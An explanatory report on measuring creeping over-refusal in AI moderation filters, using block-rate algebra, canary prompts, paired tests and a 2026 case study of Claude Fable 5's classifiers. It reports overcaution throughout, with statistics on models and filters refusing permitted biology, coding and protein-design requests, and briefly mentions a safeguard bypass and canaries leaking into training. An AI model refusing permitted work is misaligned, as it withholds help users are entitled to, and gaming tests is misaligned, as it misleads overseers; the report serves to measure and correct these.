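# Detecting Creeping Over-Refusal in Deployed Moderation Filters Without Ground-Truth Labels

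## What is creeping over-refusal, and why does the block rate not reveal it?

A moderation filter automatically screens what people send to an AI system or post on a platform, and blocks some of it. Operators use filters because a small share of requests are for things their policies forbid, such as working malware or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Every filter makes mistakes, letting some forbidden requests through and blocking some harmless ones.

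Over-refusal means blocking or declining requests that the written policy allows. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 40 papers, attributes it to overly conservative safety training and contrasts it with jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into doing something forbidden. Over-refusal creeps when small changes, none of which looks like a fault, gradually raise the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks.

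Operators have trouble noticing creeping over-refusal because they know how many requests the filter blocked but not how many of those were harmless. The system logs every block, but a deployed filter has almost no ground-truth labels, which are correct verdicts recorded by someone who has read the request.

### Thresholds, refusals and fallbacks

Many filters are classifiers, small models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. A classifier gives each request a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold the operator sets. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would block requests that score between the two as well, so the filter would catch more violations but also stop more harmless requests. To catch more violations without stopping more harmless requests, the operator needs a better classifier.

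A filter's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are violations, and likewise for other scores. If a filter with calibrated scores blocks only requests that score 0.8 or above, at most about a fifth of the requests it blocks are harmless. But calibration is reliable only for the kind of traffic on which it was checked. If the system's users change, perhaps only half of the requests that score 0.8 will be violations, and this change won't be visible in the scores.

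An operator can also filter requests by passing each one to a language model that has the policy in its prompt and asking for a verdict. The main model's learned tendency to decline certain requests is a filter too. Both can block requests without producing a score.

A blocked request does not always end in a refusal. Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and for work on building frontier AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when one of these classifiers fires in the web, desktop or mobile apps, a weaker model from the company's Opus series answers instead, which is called a fallback, and the user sees a notice. Developers who reach Fable 5 through its programming interface get a refusal with a reason code, unless they have switched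 fallback on. An operator who counted only refusals would therefore miss nearly all the cases in the apps where a classifier fires. A usable block rate is the share of all requests that the filter blocks, reroutes or refuses, whether rightly or wrongly.

### What counts as a false positive

Anyone with a log can compute the block rate, but four other quantities require the true label of each request. Prevalence is the share of requests that violate the policy, and the detection rate is the share of those violations that the filter blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. The wrong-block share is the share of blocked requests that were harmless.

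The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks. People easily confuse it with the wrong-block share, which is the share of blocked requests that were harmless, but the two can differ widely. If a filter sees a million harmless requests and blocks 1,000 of them, out of 1,200 blocks in total, its false-positive rate is 0.1% but its wrong-block share is 83%. Ordinary users would rarely have a harmless request blocked, even though most of the blocked requests a reviewer reads would be harmless.

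People can disagree about whether a request was harmless, and Yang and colleagues list unclear safety boundaries among the field's unsolved problems. For example, a scientist working on a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop. Her question about how to do so is harmless, but Anthropic counts virology among the dual-use subjects, those with both beneficial and harmful applications, that Fable 5 should leave to a weaker model. Under that policy, the filter was right to block her. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, so "harmless" means "allowed by the policy". An operator can therefore lower its false-positive count by writing a broader policy, without letting any more requests through.

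Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the company's classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it calls the blocks inside it false positives. The starting level of false positives is therefore above zero by design, and creep is a rise above the level the operator accepted.

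### How the rate can creep

Several of the causes are changes to the filter itself. Retraining a classifier on new examples moves its decision boundary for dissimilar inputs too. An engineer may lower the blocking threshold after an incident and never raise it again. An editor may add an instruction to a reviewer model's policy prompt, such as one to block advice on evading detection, and the model may then start blocking questions about radar history or wildlife photography.

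Each change can be sensible on its own. The operator learns of a bypass, patches the classifier and checks that the bypass no longer works. But the patch also blocks some harmless requests that resemble the bypass, and the people who sent them may just rephrase or give up. If every patch adds 0.02 percentage points to a false-positive rate that began at 0.2%, ten patches double the rate, even though no single patch would have stood out.

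A traffic shift can also raise the false-positive rate without any change to the filter. In a traffic shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, what users send changes but the right verdict for each item stays the same. This can affect the false-positive rate because it is an average over many kinds of harmless request. For example, suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary coding requests and 5% of harmless questions about computer security. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic and coding requests make up the rest, the overall false-positive rate is 0.149%. If some security firms then sign up and the share of security questions grows to 3%, the rate rises to 0.247%, an increase of about two thirds.

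Traffic can shift even when the users don't change, because a filter may read more than what users type. Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Connecting a mailbox or a document store gives the classifier more text to check per request, any of which can trigger it.

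Concept shift occurs when a change in the policy or the world changes the correct verdict for the same item. Consider a filter that uses a list of titles to block requests for long passages from copyrighted books. A novel first published in 1930 entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026, so a request for its opening chapter stopped being a violation that day. If nobody updates the list, the filter keeps blocking these requests. Its behaviour and block rate stay the same, but its false-positive rate rises because some of the requests it blocks are no longer violations.

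### One observed number, three unknowns

The book is an extreme case of a general problem, which a short derivation makes exact. Call the total number of requests N, the prevalence π, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. There are πN violations, and the filter blocks a fraction d of them. There are (1 − π)N harmless requests, and the filter blocks a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups of blocks and dividing by N gives the block rate b:

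b = πd + (1 − π)f

or, in words, block rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Solving for the quantity of interest gives

f = (b − πd) / (1 − π)

The operator observes b but not the prevalence, detection rate or false-positive rate on the other side of the equation. Many combinations of these three give the same b. Collecting more traffic does not help, because it only makes the estimate of b more precise.

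Take one million requests, of which the filter blocks 10,000, a block rate of 1%. Every row below fits that log equally well.

| Prevalence | Detection rate | Violations | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | False-positive rate | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 90% | 9,000 | 8,100 | 1,900 | 0.19% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 | 0.55% | 55% |
| 0.9% | 70% | 9,000 | 6,300 | 3,700 | 0.37% | 37% |
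| 1.1% | 90% | 11,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

Suppose the first row describes January and the second describes June. Prevalence has fallen from 0.9% to 0.5%, perhaps because abusive users have left for another service. The false-positive rate has nearly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.55%, and more than half of all blocks are now mistakes. Yet the block rate on the dashboard is 1% in both months. The third row could also describe June. In that case, prevalence is unchanged, but the filter catches fewer violations and blocks more harmless requests, and the two changes cancel out in the block rate.

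It is just as easy to mistake a rise in attacks for over-refusal. If prevalence rises from 0.9% to 1.5% during a wave of attacks while the detection rate and the false-positive rate stay at their January levels, the filter blocks about 15,400 requests in a million. The block rate has risen by half, and an operator who took that for over-refusal would loosen the filter during the attacks.

Such small changes in prevalence matter so much because violations are rare. If the filter catches 90% of violations and the number of blocks stays fixed, 1,000 fewer violations per million requests means 900 fewer correct blocks and 900 more wrong ones. That is a drop in prevalence of only 0.1 percentage points, and few operators could claim to know their prevalence that precisely. The 900 extra wrong blocks would raise January's total of wrong blocks by almost half.

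A change in the block rate is informative when the other terms stay constant. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.1% on the afternoon of a filter update, while the same users send the same kind of content, the update probably caused most of the increase. Even then, some of the extra blocks may be violations that the old version missed. But creep takes several months, and the assumption of steady traffic is hard to defend over that long a period.

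What the block rate always gives is a ceiling. The term πd cannot be negative, so

f ≤ b / (1 − π)

If the block rate b is 1%, the false-positive rate f cannot exceed 1.01% at a prevalence of 0.9%, or 1.06% even at a prevalence of 5%. A filter that blocks very little therefore cannot be wrongly blocking a large share of harmless traffic, and the operator needs only a rough upper limit on prevalence to calculate the maximum. An operator who knows the prevalence π can also calculate a minimum. A filter cannot catch more violations than exist, so f is at least (b − π) / (1 − π) whenever the block rate exceeds the prevalence. At 0.5% prevalence there are 5,000 violations in the million, so at least 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks must be wrong, even if the filter catches every violation.

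The ceiling is loose, though. January's false-positive rate could grow fivefold without exceeding it. The ceiling also doesn't limit the wrong-block share, which could be anything up to 100%. And it applies to the average over all traffic, not to any group within it. If biology students send 0.5% of the requests, a filter could block all of those requests and keep its block rate at 1%. Fable 5 came close to this pattern. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, found that the model's classifier blocked 43 of 120 academic questions, including all 15 from high-school biology. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% once testers counted refusals as failures. Those results are compatible with a low block rate across all users, most of whom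 never ask about biology.

### Requests, sessions and organisations

A block rate also depends on what it counts. Operators often publish the share of sessions with at least one block, and a session can hold many requests. If a filter blocks each request with probability r, and the n requests in a session are independent of one another, then

share of sessions affected = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a filter blocks 0.25% of requests and each session has 20 requests, about 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one block, assuming blocks are independent. If people give the model longer tasks and the typical session grows to 40 requests, that share nearly doubles to 9.5%, even though the filter and the per-request rate haven't changed. Converting a session rate back to a request rate also depends on session length. If 5% of sessions contain a block, the per-request rate is about 1% when sessions have 5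 requests each and about 0.05% when they have 100.

The independence assumption fits Fable 5 poorly. Anthropic explains that after a fallback the conversation stays on Opus. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same safeguard again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Repeated triggers put several blocks in one session, so the share of sessions with a block understates the number of blocks. Conversations that stay on Opus have the opposite effect, because their later requests never reach Fable's filter and are not counted.

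Organisations are a third unit. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's original estimate that its safeguard against frontier model development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard could affect a much larger share of those organisations' own requests. If each sent an average amount of traffic, and nearly all of the effect fell on them, that share would be about 30%. If they were heavy users responsible for 1% of all traffic, it would still be about 3%.

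### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Fable 5 offers an unusually well-documented case of a filter changing in public. Anthropic changed it deliberately, in a series of announced steps, so the case is not a measured slow drift, and none of its figures come from tracking one filter week by week. It is useful because the published numbers count different things, and only some of them are about false positives.

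At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This per-session block rate includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and Anthropic did not report them separately in the announcement. It did acknowledge that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. Most questions on biology and chemistry fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had chosen to release the model early with overly broad safeguards and narrow them later.

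A second change followed almost at once. Anthropic had designed the safeguard against frontier model development to work invisibly, by altering prompts or steering the model rather than by switching to Opus. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and on 10 June it reversed the plan, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The safeguard became an ordinary visible fallback. Because a count of fallbacks would now include these interventions, the measured block rate would go up even if the classifier picked out exactly the same requests as before.

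On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is a detection rate for one technique. The statement about coding is the only one in the series that reports an increase in false positives, but Anthropic didn't say how large the increase would be. A user who met more fallbacks in July than in June could not have told from the announcement whether the rise was the expected one or something worse.

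Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August and described the changes the next day. Staff had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke among users by then.

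The 85% is a fall in blocks, not in false positives, but here we can infer a good deal about false positives from it. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. If it caught exactly as many such requests as before in the same traffic, then every block that disappeared had been on a request the new rules allow, and at least 85% of the old biology classifier's blocks were wrong by those rules. The true share could be lower, because "generally" leaves room for some missed violations among the blocks that disappeared, but it is hard to see how it could be low.

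Anthropic restated the result on 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the biology safeguards "fire 85% less often for benign requests" on elementary biology and medicine. This claim is about false positives and differs from the August claim. If benign elementary questions had made up 90% of the fallbacks and the other 10% had stayed the same, an 85% cut in the benign elementary fallbacks would have reduced the total by 76.5%. The two claims agree only if elementary questions accounted for nearly all the fallbacks at launch, or if the remaining fallbacks fell by a similar proportion.

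The cybersecurity figures in the same announcement are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic says that its newest safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, but it also tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. If wrong blocks and total blocks both fell by 60%, the share of blocks that were wrong stayed the same. Part of the fall also came from a policy change. Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so a block on a vulnerability search that was correct in August would have been a mistake in September. Because of this concept shift, any before-and-after comparison of false positives depends on which month's policy is used to judge the blocks.

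Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer appears, but only for biology, copying attempts and frontier model development, the categories where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. The company evidently has an estimate for each category, but it did not publish the rates.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that early tests across three of the company's products recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of the earlier ones concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as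 before. If that means an equal detection rate on similar traffic, most of the reduction came from false positives. November's 60% can't be combined with September's figure to show that cybersecurity blocks had fallen by 84% since the summer, because September's figure was an average per session in Claude Code and November's was a count across several products.

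## Can prompts known to be harmless reveal the drift?

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 are hard to compare because the traffic, the policy and the method of counting all changed between announcements. An operator can at least keep the traffic constant by writing a set of requests it knows to be harmless, sending them to the filter every week and recording which ones the filter blocks. These test requests are called canary prompts.

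Canaries, which are prompts known to be harmless, let the operator measure the filter's false-positive rate on them without knowing the detection rate or how common violations are in user traffic. The block rate is b = πd + (1 − π)f, where π is the prevalence of violations, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A canary set contains no violations, so π is zero and b equals f. However, the false-positive rate on user traffic may be different, because users send different prompts.

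### Choosing the prompts

Some canaries should be plainly benign, like a request to solve a quadratic equation. No sensible policy forbids them, so every block is a mistake. Others should be benign but close to the policy line, like a school question about how a virus enters a cell, because a tightening filter usually starts blocking these first. The set also needs should-refuse controls, which are requests the policy clearly forbids. If blocks on the harmless prompts fall to zero, the controls show whether the filter has improved or stopped working.

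*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the test mentioned earlier, roughly follows this plan. An unaffiliated person took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question to Fable 5 in a fresh session, always with the same instruction to reply with only a letter. It then sent the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8 as a control.

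| Kind of question | Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly benign | Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Near the line | High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Near the line | College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Near the line | College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Expected to trigger | Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
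| Expected to trigger | Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so a fault in the script can't explain the blocks. Fable 5's filter blocked every high-school biology question but let through four on virology, which suggests that it was reacting to biological vocabulary more than to danger. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because it depends on the mix of subjects. The filter blocked none of the 45 plainly benign questions, but it could still have a false-block rate of several percent, since a filter that wrongly blocked 6% of such questions would let all 45 through about one time in 16.

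The test had no real should-refuse controls, since an exam question about virology is harmless even if Anthropic wanted a weaker model to answer it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) did include them, as a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. Its main set has 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the target changes, for example from a human protein to one from the tuberculosis bacterium to a bacterial toxin. In May 2026 the team sent every prompt to 19 models five times, with the same system prompt.

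Refusal rates on the benign prompts ranged from 0% to 91.5%, with the highest from Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The low rates need to be read alongside the results on the control prompts, which models should refuse. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, refused just 0.4% of the benign prompts, but it also refused only one of its 75 attempts at the control prompts. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, did much better, refusing 3.0% of the benign prompts and all 75 attempts at the control prompts.

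Weidener and colleagues sorted their prompts using biological databases, not the policies of the companies whose models they tested, so a refusal in their benign group is a false positive in the sense used here only if the company's policy allows the request. An operator can avoid this problem by labelling its canaries against its own policy and recording the policy version.

### What counts as a block

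The wording, system prompt, sampling settings, client software and type of account should stay the same from run to run, so that only the filter can differ. The operator also needs a written rule for counting blocks, because a filter can withhold an answer in several ways. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguished error messages, canned messages and generated refusals when they examined how 14 models described political figures. They treated the omission of important facts separately. With fallbacks added, the list looks like this:

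| Outcome | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Error | The interface returns an error or reason code and no answer |
| Canned message | Identical text comes back for clearly different prompts |
| Generated refusal | A person or a second model reads the reply and judges it |
| Silent fallback | The log shows that another model answered |
| Evasive partial answer | The reply lacks material that a reference answer contains |

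Blocks are easiest to miss when another model silently takes over. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and that Opus took over partway through. Anyone who read only the answers would have counted no blocks.

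This casts some doubt on the MMLU figures too. That test also ran through Claude Code, but the blocks appeared as explicit errors, so Claude Code evidently handled blocks in more than one way. The script checked only the final result or the error message, so if Opus had silently answered any of the other 77 questions, the script would have counted them as allowed. The count of 43 blocks should therefore be treated as a minimum.

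Partial answers can matter as much as refusals. Across all 19 models, Weidener and colleagues counted strict refusals in 20.0% of attempts at benign prompts. Including replies that hedged, left out important parts or deflected raised the figure to 38.0%. If a company trains its model to give cautious summaries where it used to refuse, the refusal count will fall, but users still won't get what they asked for.

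### How many prompts it takes

Suppose an operator writes a new set of harmless prompts each quarter and compares the block rates. If the true rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts it needs each time is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 1.0%, the operator needs about 4,700 prompts each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 4,000 independent replies per model to tell 0.4% from 0.9%.

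Slow creep is much harder to detect this way. In the previous section's example, ten patches each added 0.02 percentage points to a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The operator would need about 11,700 prompts each time it measured the rate to detect the combined effect, and about 820,000 to detect the first patch alone.

Sending the same prompts again takes far fewer prompts than sending new ones, because differences between prompts no longer add noise. The operator can look only at the prompts whose verdicts changed. If the filter has not become stricter or looser overall, each of these is as likely to be newly allowed as newly blocked. The chance that six changes all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. So six newly blocked prompts and none newly allowed are enough to reject chance at the 5% level, while five are not (p = 0.06). This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

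Newly allowed prompts weaken the evidence of drift. For example, eight newly blocked prompts and two newly allowed ones give p = 0.11. If the block rate rises by half a percentage point and all the changes are new blocks, testing about 1,600 prompts gives an 80% chance of finding at least six new blocks. The operator can reuse the same prompts next quarter.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but six rewordings of one question about vaccines are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Kaplan found that similarity among paraphrases in his data multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

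### What a single changed verdict proves

A deterministic filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, and a classifier with a fixed threshold usually comes close to this. If a deterministic filter allowed a canary prompt on Monday and blocks it on Tuesday, then the classifier, the threshold or the software that prepares the text has changed. One such prompt is enough to prove this without a significance test.

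One changed prompt doesn't show how many users the change affects, though. If one canary in 1,000 is newly blocked, and the canaries were a random sample of some kind of request, the share of such requests newly blocked could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The number of people affected also depends on how often users send requests of that kind, which the canaries don't measure. The operator already knows that the filter changed, but the paired test still helps it judge whether the change mostly made the filter stricter.

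Filters that sample their verdicts can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has changed the model. If a reviewer model blocks a prompt in 10% of runs, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that other requests processed by the server at the same time can slightly alter the model's calculations. So the operator has to run each canary several times before and after a suspected change.

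### Two canary sets that caught a change

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public monitoring system that uses 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics as canaries. Most of the topics come from the research list of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese web. The team fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not alter the test. Every two weeks in summer 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and they added GPT-5 after its release in August.

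Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% of the pages for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. The team also saw changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

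These jumps come from very few pages. The 20% for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and two new refusals are not significant in a paired test (p = 0.5). If the Israel topic also had ten pages, its rise was four new refusals, which gives p = 0.13. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent. It refused 173 pages on some dates but repeated them on others, and that is more pages than the 120 or so it refused in an average round. Testing 52 categories at the 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms per round.

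Dai and colleagues therefore treated a jump in refusals as a reason to investigate further. When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose as well, they ran four pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, and it refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before, and it never refused the unrelated control page, "Skilled worker". This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing abortion pages in September, but weaker evidence that it had started recently. A model that refuses a page 75% of the time will still not refuse it in one run out of four, so the team would have needed repeated runs in August too to show that the refusals were new.

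One such round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and the team estimates that repeating queries to get error margins could multiply the cost by a hundred. Shorter canaries would reduce the cost and avoid confusing refusals over length with refusals over content. In AI Watchman, length was a reason given in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, even after the team had cut the text and tried again.

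*RefusalBench* gives a clearer result because it ran every prompt five times and took the majority verdict. It compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, no verdict changed. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts went from allowed to refused and none went the other way. If new refusals and new answers were equally likely, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about one in four million. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were in the benign group, where the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. All three versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so on this test the stricter version caught no more of them.

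Weidener and colleagues could not tell whether the change was in the model or in a separate filter. Almost all refusals (99.8%) from the Anthropic models they tested had the same reason code, which suggests a filter with a few standard messages. The effect on a user who wanted help with a human protein was the same either way.

### Prompts on the boundary

Canaries, the prompts known to be harmless, differ greatly in how small a change they can reveal. If a filter blocks prompts that score 0.80 or higher, a canary that scores 0.79 becomes blocked when its score rises by 0.01, while one that scores 0.02 stays allowed until its score has risen by 0.78. The operator could send thousands of prompts like the second one for years without detecting the drift.

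Without access to scores, an outsider can find the boundary by looking for prompts that get inconsistent answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, turned this into a method called B3IT. A language model gives a numerical score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that it could produce next. If the two best tokens have logits that differ by g, and the sampling temperature is T, then the model picks the better of the two with probability

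1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When g is zero, the two tokens each appear half the time. If an update then changes g by 0.01 and T is 0.001, one token's probability jumps from 50% to more than 99.99%. If g had been 1, the same update would have made no visible difference, because the model would have picked the same token every time before and after it. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature falls towards zero, a small change to the model becomes ever easier to detect if two or more tokens tie for first place, and ever harder if one token leads.

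The team sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then sampled each of these 50 times as a baseline. Each later check used five prompts with three samples apiece. The team tested this method, B3IT, on models they had deliberately altered. It scored 0.9 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that used only the model's output scored 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial services, the team found eight lasting changes. They confirmed one from the public log of the provider, which had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

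A related method is even cheaper, but it works only if the service reveals the probabilities of its candidate tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the average log probabilities from one day to the next. They flagged 37 suspected changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service hourly would cost 14 cents a year.

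Both methods can show that a model has changed but not whether it has become stricter. They can also miss a change in a separate filter, because a filter that screens for dangerous biology is unlikely to be triggered by the letter "x". This may be why the log-probability study flagged no changes at any of its 19 OpenAI services in a year when AI Watchman recorded sharp jumps on GPT-4.1, although some of those jumps may have been noise.

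An operator can apply the same idea to its own filter, using harmless prompts that score just below the threshold or that a reviewer model blocks about half the time. The baseline has to come from fresh runs after the prompts are selected, as it does in B3IT. If the operator instead runs a large pool once and keeps the borderline prompts that got through, many of them will be blocked next time by chance, and the filter will seem to have tightened even if it hasn't.

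### Calibrating with known doses

When a canary set shows no change, the operator needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan compares this to checking a laboratory scale against known weights. He studied a different kind of drift, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) makes a model behave worse. He trained copies of two small open models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%, and measured how the copies answered questions on subjects such as self-interest and human oversight.

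He first compared each copy with itself. Any difference between two samples from the same model is noise, and on self-interest the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. He then calculated the smallest drift each set of questions would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about 3 percentage points for one model and 6.5 to 11 in other comparisons. Halving the detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

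An operator can check how sensitive its canaries are by deliberately making a test copy of the filter over-refuse. It could lower the copy's threshold from 0.80 to 0.79, then 0.77, then 0.75, and count the newly blocked canaries at each step. Or it could retrain the classifier with 1%, 5% and 10% of the harmless examples wrongly marked as violations. If no canaries are newly blocked until the threshold reaches 0.75, a month without newly blocked canaries rules out a change of about that size but not a smaller one. Running the altered copies over a day of stored traffic would also show how many extra real requests each change blocks. Real drift may not resemble any of these changes, so it makes sense to try several kinds.

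One of Kaplan's models can reason before it answers. The copy trained on 75% harmful advice differed from the copy trained on none by only 1.2 points on self-interest with reasoning on, but by 30.4 points with reasoning off. An operator that shortens its reviewer model's reasoning in production to save money, but leaves it at full length for the canaries, may in effect be testing a different filter. The unmodified model's readings also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a good reason to run an unchanged control model alongside the filter every time.

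### Where canaries mislead

Canaries don't resemble real traffic. They tend to be short, tidy and sent from a test account, while a user's question may come with an hour of conversation and a folder of documents, all of which Fable 5's checks read. An operator can place canaries inside realistic conversations and attach ordinary files. It can also estimate the false-positive rate for each kind of request and weight it by that kind's share of traffic. In the earlier example, where a growing share of security questions raised the false-positive rate, a fixed set of canaries would have shown no change because the filter hadn't changed. Up-to-date weights would have revealed the rise, provided the operator knew what its users were asking.

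Canaries can also leak into training. Once a set is public, its prompts may end up in the data for the next model, which then handles them well without handling similar requests any better. The same happens inside a company when an engineer sees a blocked canary and adds it to the training examples as "allowed". The measured block rate falls, but a user who words the question differently still gets blocked. The usual remedy is to hold some prompts back. Weidener and colleagues published their main prompts but released only a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the 15 should-refuse prompts, so that anyone who later obtains the text can check that it is the original. An operator could give its engineers one set and withhold a second. If the block rate falls on the first set but not on the second, someone has tuned the filter to the first set.

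A provider that knows outsiders are watching might treat their test prompts differently from other prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note this risk, but think getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update. When a company tests its own filter, an accident is more likely, such as a cache returning last week's result without running the filter.

The prompts become outdated over time. A policy change can turn a should-refuse control into an allowed request, as with the novel that entered the public domain. Filters also develop new refusal patterns that old prompts don't test. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, address this second problem by generating new prompts for each model. They train a smaller "detector" model to imitate the target model's refusals, then use it to find harmless prompts that the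 target is likely to refuse. Their collection, OverBench, holds 450,000 samples for 25 models.

New prompts break the pairing. If the filter blocks 8% of this month's set and blocked 5% of last month's, the filter may be stricter or the generator may have found harder prompts. The operator can settle this by running the new prompts through a frozen earlier version of the filter. Without a frozen version, the operator can run the old and new sets side by side for a while, or replace only a tenth of the prompts at a time. Someone also has to check that the generated prompts are harmless, since a program that searches for refusals will sometimes find prompts that the filter was right to block.

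Real traffic from senders who almost never break the rules avoids several of these problems. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 844,000 posts on the social network Bluesky from 194 verified organisations, including news outlets, universities and government bodies. They read a sample of 1,000 posts and found that none broke the rules. Neither Bluesky's moderation system nor any of the AI models they tested flagged any of the 1,000. An AI company could similarly watch the block rate for hospitals, universities or its own staff. Nobody has to write these requests, they change as the world changes, and there may be enough of them to detect the small steps that would otherwise take 820,000 canaries to detect.

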